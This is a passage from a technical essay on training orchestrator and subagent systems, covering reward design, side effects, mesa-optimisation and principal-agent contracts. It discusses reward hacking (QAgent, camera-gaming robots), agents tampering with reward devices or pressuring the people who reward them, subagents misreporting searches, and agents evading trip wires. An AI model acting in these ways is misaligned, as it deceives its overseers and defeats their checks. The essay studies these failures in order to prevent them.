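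where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed n times out of n. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, and four in four give 0.996. Two successes in four give 0.92, more than one in one, although the success rate is only half as high. The formula therefore measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can work at all, which isn't quite the same as how well it works.

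Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator, E3-Orch, and compared it with other methods on seven benchmarks. All the methods used the same subagent models, and those with an orchestrator used the same orchestrator model. E3-Orch had the highest score on every benchmark, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. This is better evidence for the training method than Moonshot's comparison, because a larger model or better subagents can't explain the difference.

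They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the tree of shared histories, the average score on the two research benchmarks fell from 14.2 to 10.0. Removing the cost reward lowered average scores by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, but increased the subagents' weighted token use by 24% to 82%. So an orchestrator trained without a cost penalty can waste a lot of computation while doing the task almost as well. PARL could allow the same waste, because its critical steps don't count work done in parallel.

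The cost reward also affected whether the orchestrator called a cheap, weak subagent or a more expensive, stronger one. During training, the cheap subagent's share of the calls rose from 62% to 77% on GAIA but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, so the orchestrator had not simply learned to pick the cheaper one.

Another test supports keeping the two levels separate. Liu and colleagues trained the orchestrator with subagents based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, then replaced that model with the stronger GPT-5-mini. The score on GAIA rose from 20.5 to 45.7 without further training of the orchestrator. The other methods also improved, and the best of them reached 43.1, but E3-Orch stayed ahead on all seven benchmarks. This suggests that what an orchestrator learns with one set of subagents can still be useful with another, so designers may be able to upgrade frozen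 subagents without retraining the orchestrator.

### Right answers by the wrong route

PARL's extra terms are temporary because Moonshot cares about the result, not how many subagents produce it. In some jobs, how a system reaches its answer matters too. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained a supervisor agent to judge how strong the evidence is that a gene causes a disease. Clinical experts follow a standard procedure for this and must record the evidence behind each judgement so that others can check and update it.

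The supervisor reads the abstracts of relevant articles and can call six subagents, each of which looks for one kind of experimental evidence in a full article. The supervisor then puts the gene in one of five classes, from "Definitive" to "No Known Disease Relationship". Its reward is the average of two parts.

The outcome part is 4 for the correct class and falls by 2 for each class the answer is away from it, to a minimum of −4. The process part compares the supervisor's calls with those that match the experts' records:

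R_process = 8s³ − 4

Here s is the F1 score of the calls, which is 1 if the supervisor sends exactly the right subagents to the right articles. Malformed calls incur an extra penalty. Suppose the records call for four pairs of subagent and article, and the supervisor makes four calls, three of which are correct. Then s is 0.75 and the process reward is about −0.6, compared with 4 for a perfect set of calls.

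During training, the supervisor received answers taken from the experts' records instead of the subagents' reports. This saved computation and removed the noise from subagents' mistakes, but the supervisor got no practice in handling the mistakes that real subagents make.

The following results are for a supervisor and frozen subagents based on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Supervisor | Correct class | Exactly the right calls | F1 for evidence found |
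|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5% | 10.5% | 0.417 |
| Trained on outcome only | 73.2% | 8.2% | 0.392 |
| Trained on outcome and process | 73.2% | 45.5% | 0.520 |

With only the outcome reward, the supervisor became much better at choosing the class but slightly worse at collecting the evidence for it. This may be because it learned which classes are most common. Adding the process reward improved its calls and the evidence without lowering its accuracy. Comparing only the final answers would have shown no difference between the two trained supervisors.

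This is strong evidence that a sparse reward at the top can leave the orchestrator delegating badly, even when its answers improve. But the remedy depends on expert records of which subagent should have read which article. PARL's extra terms don't need such records, because a program can count subagents and finished subtasks. This difference matters a good deal for the 2016 oversight proposal, which was meant to reduce the need for human judgement.

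The study also gives little support for the idea that a hierarchy improves accuracy. A single agent trained on outcome and process did better than the supervisor on both measures, choosing the correct class 78.6% of the time and scoring an F1 of 0.557 for the evidence. Lee and colleagues still prefer the hierarchy because each subagent writes a separate explanation for its kind of evidence, which fits the way clinicians work.

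### An outside test of orchestration

Moonshot's figures reflect the combined skill of the orchestrator and its subagents. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to measure the orchestrator alone. Every orchestrator they test chooses from the same pool of subagent models and can't use tools or solve the task itself. The benchmark has 400 problems of eight types, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing long surveys.

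Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth out of ten models overall, with an average score of 32.8, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. On the benchmark's version of WideSearch, K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. K2.5 did better on tasks that depend on giving the right job to the right subagent, coming second at finding software faults and at a treasure-hunting game.

Gao and colleagues also measured how well the models used parallel work. K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate (the average number of subagents running at once), but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a lower rate, because time savings depend on whether the subagents do useful work without waiting for or repeating each other.

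We would expect this pattern if the bonus for creating subagents early in PARL had left K2.5 with a lasting tendency to create them. But Qwen3.5-397B also had a very high parallelism rate, so a model may have this tendency for other reasons. Settling the question would require a version of K2.5 trained without PARL, which SwarmBench doesn't include.

The low scores also don't show that Agent Swarm works badly, because K2.5 was working with unfamiliar subagents under different rules, and in Moonshot's system the orchestrator can search and run code itself. But the scores do suggest that K2.5's training may not carry over well to other systems, which would limit one of the benefits of freezing the subagents. E3-Orch kept its advantage when its subagents changed, but its way of working stayed the same.

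Across all the models, the weakest part of orchestration was combining the subagents' results into a final answer. Gao and colleagues scored this with a language model, so the measurement may be biased, but it points to a gap in PARL's reward. The two extra terms reward the orchestrator for creating subagents and getting subtasks finished, but only the task reward depends on how it uses the subagents' results.

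Written notes can also improve an orchestrator without further training. Gao and colleagues had language models summarise earlier runs into notes on how to divide tasks and what each subagent model does well, then added these notes to GPT-5.4's instructions. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 at finding software faults and from 48.2 to 54.7 at long writing, with smaller gains on two other tasks. The notes also helped other models in 14 of 16 tests. They came from runs on the same benchmark, so they might help less with new kinds of task, but people can read and correct them, which is much harder with behaviour learned through reinforcement learning.

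## When subagents earn their reward and fail the task

Moonshot's orchestrator could earn a bonus by creating useless subagents, and M-GRPO's subagent might earn a good grade for an unhelpful report. Amodei and colleagues warned in a 2016 footnote that subagents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals. At least three different faults can cause such failures, and fixing one may not fix the others.

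### Three faults in one cleaning robot

Suppose a top-level agent sends a cleaning subagent to a meeting room the night before a meeting. In the morning, the user judges whether the room is ready.

The subgoal may not serve the task. For example, if the top-level agent tells a subagent to clear the table before a meeting, the subagent may also remove the printed agendas. Dietterich's recursively optimal policies can likewise perform the whole task badly even when they complete every subtask perfectly.

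The synthetic reward may not capture the subgoal. For example, the top-level agent sensibly chooses a clean floor as the subgoal, but the designers measure cleanliness by counting the stains in the robot's camera image. The subagent can then earn its reward by parking in front of a white wall instead of cleaning the floor.

Finally, the subagent may have learned a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Suppose they reward it for putting rubbish in a bin, and every bin in the training offices is red. "Put rubbish in a bin" and "put rubbish in something red" then earn the same reward throughout training. If the subagent learned the second goal and is moved to an office with grey bins and a red post tray, it will put the rubbish in the tray.

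| Fault | Synthetic reward | Subgoal | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subgoal doesn't serve the task | High | Achieved | The top-level agent's subgoals |
| The reward doesn't capture the subgoal | High | Not achieved | The reward |
| The subagent has learned another aim | High in training, low in the new office | Not achieved | The training situations |

The user is unhappy in all three cases, so the designers can't tell from the task reward alone what to repair. They also need a record of the synthetic reward and a separate check on the subgoal. For the red tray, they have to keep recording the synthetic reward after training, even though the system no longer needs it for learning.

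### What it costs to protect a vase

Amodei and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path.

Suppose our subagent loses 0.01 per step and can save 10 steps by driving through a vase. Breaking the vase raises its reward by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 but lowers the task reward by 5. A subagent whose reward depends only on its subgoal will break the vase. We could attribute this to the subgoal, which omits the vase, or to the reward, which leaves out what anyone giving such an order would take for granted.

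Now suppose the designers add a share β of the task reward:

subagent's reward = synthetic reward + β × task reward

Breaking the vase now changes the subagent's reward by 0.1 − 5β. This is negative if β is above 0.02, so giving the subagent just over 2% of the task reward is enough to protect the vase. FeUdal Networks gave its subagent the whole task reward, which is 50 times that threshold.

This calculation assumes that the user notices the damage and that the whole penalty reaches the subagent responsible without delay. In the table below, each row after the first changes one of these assumptions:

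| After the vase breaks | Penalty the subagent can expect, before multiplying by β | Share β needed |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent gets the full penalty at once | 5 | 0.02 |
| The user notices only one breakage in ten | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Twenty subagents split the penalty equally | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| The penalty comes 500 steps later, with γ = 0.99 | 0.033 | About 3 |
| Nobody ever checks the vases | 0 | No share is enough |

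If the problems in the three middle rows occur together, β has to be about 600. The subagent's own reward would then hardly count, and the subagent would again have to learn from a rare signal about the whole office.

Giving all twenty subagents the full penalty avoids diluting it, but it also punishes nineteen careful subagents when one is careless. Each subagent's penalty then depends partly on what the others do, and the same kind of noise makes free-riding possible in teams of language models.

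A subagent that learns by trial and error also has to break some vases before it learns the penalty for breaking them. Amodei and colleagues suggest doing as much of this exploration as possible in simulation, though they expect some real-world exploration will always be necessary.

### Rules against damage

Designers could penalise the breakage directly instead of waiting for the user's inspection. A penalty of 0.2 would outweigh the 0.1 that the subagent saves. But a robot can also short a socket or scrape a wall, and a list of every possible kind of damage would be very long.

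A more general rule penalises any change to the environment. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a penalty is hard to define. If it measures how far the room has moved from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The penalty then excludes changes that people make, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

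The penalty also discourages changes that the user wants. Suppose the subagent loses 0.11 for each object it moves, just enough to protect the vase, and earns 1 for a clean floor. It would lose 2.2 by moving 20 chairs to clean underneath them, so it leaves the floor dirty.

Amodei and colleagues also propose learning the penalty from many different tasks, because side effects may have more in common than the tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. This could suit a hierarchy especially well, since all the subagents in an office could use the same penalty. But the penalty would still be learned, and a subagent might cause damage that it doesn't cover.

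A penalty only discourages the subagent from doing something, but designers can also enforce a limit from outside, whatever the subagent's policy. In one of the 2016 examples, a fixed program takes over from a helicopter's learned policy when it flies too close to the ground. A similar program could stop the cleaning robot's wheels near glass. This is the most dependable protection against a known danger, but Amodei and colleagues expect it to work only when the dangers are few and the designers know them all in advance.

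### When the subagent supplies the evidence

Judging the cleaning subagent is harder than comparing two positions in a maze, because the subagent aims the camera that supplies the evidence.

Changing the reward formula may only change how the agent exploits it. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut its eyes. If it is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may make more of them. If designers notice that a robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach, it could pour the bleach down the drain. Each of these measures correlates with good cleaning until a learner starts to maximise it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

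Amodei and colleagues also consider more direct tampering. Every reward comes from a physical device or a piece of software, and an agent with enough freedom of action could alter the device or software. If a person gives the reward, the agent may have a reason to pressure or harm that person.

A language-model subagent can write the evidence used to grade it. If the grader sees only the final report, a subagent that ran no searches can earn a high grade by describing a thorough search. A search log that the subagent can't edit would expose this. To detect whether the subagent left out an inconvenient result, the grader would also have to read the search results.

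A subagent may misreport its work, or do more than its instructions allow, because of a badly designed reward, its pretraining text, or an ambiguous instruction. To attribute the behaviour to the reward design, we need to know that another agent delegated the work and what each agent earned reward for.

### QAgent: rewarding the wrong skill

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) come close to meeting this standard in *QAgent*. They trained a search agent to find passages for a second language model, the generator, which uses them to answer a question. The rewards are public, but the generator doesn't choose subtasks, so this is not a full hierarchy.

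The search agent is a 3-billion-parameter model. It plans, writes search queries, reads what comes back and considers what is still missing, then searches again if necessary. In the first stage of training, it also answers the question itself:

R₁ = 1 if its own answer is correct and its format is valid, and 0 otherwise

An agent can increase this reward by finding better passages or by getting better at extracting answers from whatever it has found, but only finding better passages helps the generator. Jiang, Shen and colleagues report that the two skills improve together early in training, but that later the agent increasingly earns its reward through extraction. They consider this a form of reward hacking, because the agent's job is to search. Of the three faults, this is the one where the reward doesn't capture the subgoal.

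*Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes the same fault as a preference for "shallow, easily copyable evidence". That goes further than the original results, in which Jiang, Shen and colleagues illustrate the drift with a training run of an earlier agent, Search-R1. They measure how well the agent finds and uses information, but not how easy the passages it retrieves are to copy.

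The second stage of training judges the search agent mainly by what another model can do with its passages:

R₂ = (1 if the frozen generator's answer is correct) + 0.5 × (1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the search agent's record)

The following are the average percentages of correct answers on five sets of questions, when a frozen generator answers from the agent's passages:

| Search agent's training | 3-billion-parameter generator | 7-billion-parameter generator |
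|---|---|---|
| None | 24.82 | 26.95 |
| First stage | 26.63 | 29.82 |
| Both stages | 29.23 | 31.94 |

The second stage added 2 to 3 points on average, but unevenly. With the smaller generator, the score on WebQuestions rose from 30.91 to 36.32, while the score on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, fell from 5.40 to 5.20. Some of the improvement may come from more training, because the comparison didn't include an agent that continued with the first reward for the same extra time.

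Jiang, Shen and colleagues ran another test that gives better evidence about what each reward taught. They gave the trained models the same passage for each question and asked them to answer. The model from the first stage did best. The second reward gave the agent less incentive to answer well, and its answers got worse during the second stage while its searches became more useful to the generator.

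The new reward may also have a loophole. The search agent can earn the extra 0.5 without helping the generator, for instance by writing down many possible answers. Jiang, Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make the agent find more varied passages. They penalised repetition and adjusted for overlap between passages, but every version led to severe reward hacking. They explain that variety and quantity are closely related, so the agent may add irrelevant passages.

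### Checking what the work is good for

Another search agent, s3, earns reward only for the improvement it makes. As Jiang, Lin and colleagues describe it, the system runs a frozen generator with the agent's documents and with those from an ordinary search, then subtracts:

reward = accuracy with the agent's documents − accuracy with ordinary documents

If the generator answers a question correctly both with and without the agent's documents, the agent earns 0, so it gets no credit for easy questions. If its documents turn a right answer into a wrong one, it earns −1. The survey reports an average accuracy of 58.9% after training on 2,400 examples, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1, but cautions that such comparisons between systems may also reflect other differences.

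Both checks use questions whose answers the designers already know. For the cleaning robot, the equivalent would be holding a meeting in the room to see whether anything was missing, which takes time and may not reveal the stain behind the door. The generator's judgments can also be wrong. A larger generator made QAgent's training more stable, but a smaller one gave better results overall. Jiang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the passages must contain enough information if a weak model can answer from them.

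Designers can also combine different measures of the same goal, perhaps by taking the lowest score, as Amodei and colleagues suggest. If the robot's camera gives the floor a score of 1 and a ceiling camera gives it 0.2, the subagent earns 0.2 and gains nothing by facing the wall. But sliding a rug over the stain would hide it from both cameras, so adding measures helps less when they share a weakness.

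They also suggest trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent should leave alone. For example, the designers could give the robot access to a switch that resets the stain counter, and stop the robot if it presses the switch. This wouldn't repair the reward, but it would reveal that something was wrong. A capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat in another way.

### Aims that nobody wrote down

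A better check wouldn't have stopped the robot from putting rubbish in the red tray, because the reward was already correct. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may go to the doors or to the red objects, since either policy would have earned full reward in training.

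Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with learned models that are optimisers, meaning systems that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is also an optimiser, because it searches for model parameters that earn high reward. They call it the base optimiser. If it produces a model that is itself an optimiser, they call that model a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

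A model can fail in a new setting without being an optimiser. A subagent with a simple habit of driving towards red might get stuck behind the first chair. A subagent that plans could move the chair, open a cupboard and find another red tray. It would still be capable in the new office, but it would be pursuing the wrong objective.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which means making the training reward match what the designers intend, from inner alignment, which means making the learned objective match the training reward. For a subagent, bad subgoals and bad synthetic rewards are outer alignment problems. The red tray is an inner alignment problem if the subagent is an optimiser.

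"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns against confusing a mesa-optimiser with a subagent. The designers of a hierarchy build its subagents and decide what reward each one receives. A mesa-optimiser is an ordinary neural network that has learned to carry out a search, perhaps without anyone intending it, and nobody writes its objective. A subagent may be a mesa-optimiser, but so may the top-level agent or a flat agent with no subagents, so removing the hierarchy doesn't rule out mesa-optimisers.

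Their argument was theoretical, and in 2019 they thought that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They added that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. Designers can still look for the behaviour by training with bins of many colours, then testing the subagent in offices unlike those it trained in. If the subagent passes, that is good evidence of how it will behave in offices similar to the test ones, but weaker evidence for other offices.

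### Are narrow subagents safer?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that keeping each system's tasks restricted may make mesa-optimisers less likely. They support this with a simple model of how training divides its effort. They measure effort in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possible policies. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits to build a search process that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations:

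bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that each bit of search costs 10 bits to build:

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without search (x = 0) | Bits per situation with maximum search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, learning a separate habit for each situation works better than learning to search when there are five situations, but not when there are 100. A subagent that only empties bins may therefore need no internal search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are questionable. Even if the model is right, the top-level agent still has to handle the full variety of situations, so a hierarchy may only shift the pressure to learn to search from the subagents to it.

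Drexler (2019) makes the broader case for narrow systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objects to the common practice of treating advanced AI as a single rational mind with a goal, and proposes looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what services those systems provide. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This includes translating a book, however much knowledge that takes, but excludes an agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely.

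A subagent in the two-level loop fits this definition fairly well, because it has one subgoal and at most k steps to reach it. If the cleaning subagent has ten minutes and no key to the server room, it can do only limited damage even with a bad reward. People can also test it on its one job. These are good reasons to give a subagent no more time or access than it needs.

But limits on individual services don't necessarily limit the whole system. A top-level agent can pursue a goal for years by calling one ten-minute service after another. Drexler's approach also considers the system as a whole. His later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and those services can include AI research.

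Harm can also come from combining actions that are safe on their own. Suppose one subagent moves computers onto the floor to dust the desks while another mops the floor. Both earn full reward, but together they destroy the computers. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the problem.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects instead that Drexler's report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. The report neglected foundation models, which learn from broad data and can then do many tasks. Both agents in M-GRPO started as copies of the same general model, so the subagent had a narrow job but broad abilities. Any limits on such a subagent have to come mainly from its tools, access and time. The training argument of Hubinger and colleagues is also less reassuring here, because a foundation model's training is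 broad.

A narrow role usefully limits what one subagent can do, especially if something outside the subagent enforces it, but it is much weaker evidence about what the whole system will do. These arguments are largely conceptual, though research on interacting agents shows that individual rewards can lead to poor joint results.

### Contracts

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies one such case, the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. When the red agent takes a blue coin, it gains 0.2, but the blue agent loses a chance to earn 1. Agents that learn separately from these rewards take each other's coins, which lowers their total reward.

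Ivanov and colleagues address this with contracts from economics. In principal-agent theory, a principal wants an agent to do some work but can see only the outcome, not the agent's actions. The principal therefore offers a contract that states a payment for each possible outcome. The agent chooses the action that maximizes its expected payment minus the cost of its effort. In a hierarchy, the top-level agent could act as the principal and the subagent as the agent.

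Their paper includes a small example, which we can recast as a cleaning job. Careful cleaning takes effort that lowers the subagent's payoff by 0.8, and it leaves the room tidy 90% of the time. Careless cleaning doesn't lower the payoff and leaves the room tidy 10% of the time. A tidy room is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the top-level agent.

If the top-level agent gives the subagent b of its own reward for a tidy room, the subagent expects 0.9b − 0.8 from careful work and 0.1b from careless work. The subagent therefore does at least as well by working carefully when b is at least 1. If b = 1 and the subagent breaks the tie in favour of careful work, the top-level agent expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5, compared with about 0.16 without a contract.

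A small mistake in the contract can greatly reduce the top-level agent's expected gain. With b = 0.99, the subagent expects 0.091 from careful work and 0.099 from careless work, so it switches to careless work and the top-level agent's expected gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues suggest a small extra payment to guard against such errors. With b = 1.01, the subagent works carefully and the top-level agent still expects 0.49.

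One way to find contracts for longer tasks is to alternate between two stages. The agent learns its best response to the current contracts, and the principal then improves the contracts given that response. If both stages are exact and the task lasts T steps, this process provably reaches an equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. In experiments on small random games, where the learning was approximate, the principal came within 1% to 2% of the best possible result.

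In the Coin Game, the principal tried to maximise the agents' total reward while paying them as little as possible. It learned contracts that matched the results of fully cooperative agents while paying out just over 30% of the total reward. When Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents from scratch under these contracts, the total reward stayed close to the best possible. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid the agents a constant proportion of the total reward, did much worse because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

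This is good evidence that a reward aimed at particular decisions can work better than an equally large shared reward. In this version of the game, the principal could see what both agents did, so the experiment didn't test whether contracts can control work the principal can't see. On a smaller grid, the contracts also needed a form of the extra payment to work well.

The budget may matter less inside a hierarchy, where a reward is just a number used in training. A designer who controls all the agents could give each one the full task reward, though the signal would be noisier. Ivanov and colleagues developed their method for agents that belong to different owners, where the principal can't change how an agent learns and has to pay to influence it.

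Contracts also assume that the agent responds to its payments. A contract could correct a subagent that cleans carelessly because careful work isn't worth the effort. But if a trained subagent puts rubbish in red trays, offering it a different payment would change nothing unless it started learning again.

Even when a subagent does respond, the contract has to cover the right outcomes. Payments in this theory can't be negative, so the top-level agent can't fine the subagent for breaking the vase. It can offer a bonus for leaving the vase intact, which has to be more than the 0.1 the subagent saves by breaking it. If the check catches only one breakage in ten, the bonus has to be more than 1.
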